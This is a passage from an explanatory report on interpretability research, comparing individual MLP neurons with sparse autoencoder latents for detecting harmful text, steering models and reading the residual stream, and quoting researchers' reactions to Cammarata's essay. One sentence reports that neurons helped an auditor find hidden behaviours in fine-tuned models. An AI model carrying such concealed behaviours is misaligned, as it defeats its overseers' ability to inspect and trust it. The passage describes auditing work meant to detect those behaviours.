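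In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave neurons practical tests much like those autoencoders had failed. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Like latents, neurons do worse than trained classifiers, but they need no extra training and are the same for everyone who studies the network, whereas two autoencoders trained from different seeds don't learn the same latents.

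The neuron results don't apply everywhere people use autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream, which has no MLP neurons, and its individual channels did much worse than latents in their tests. Reading the residual stream still requires a probe, an autoencoder or some other tool.

The news summary quotes three researchers who were less enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-authored several of the newer autoencoder methods, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter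 is still an open question. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such combinations, so the answer will also determine how far researchers can use individual neurons instead.
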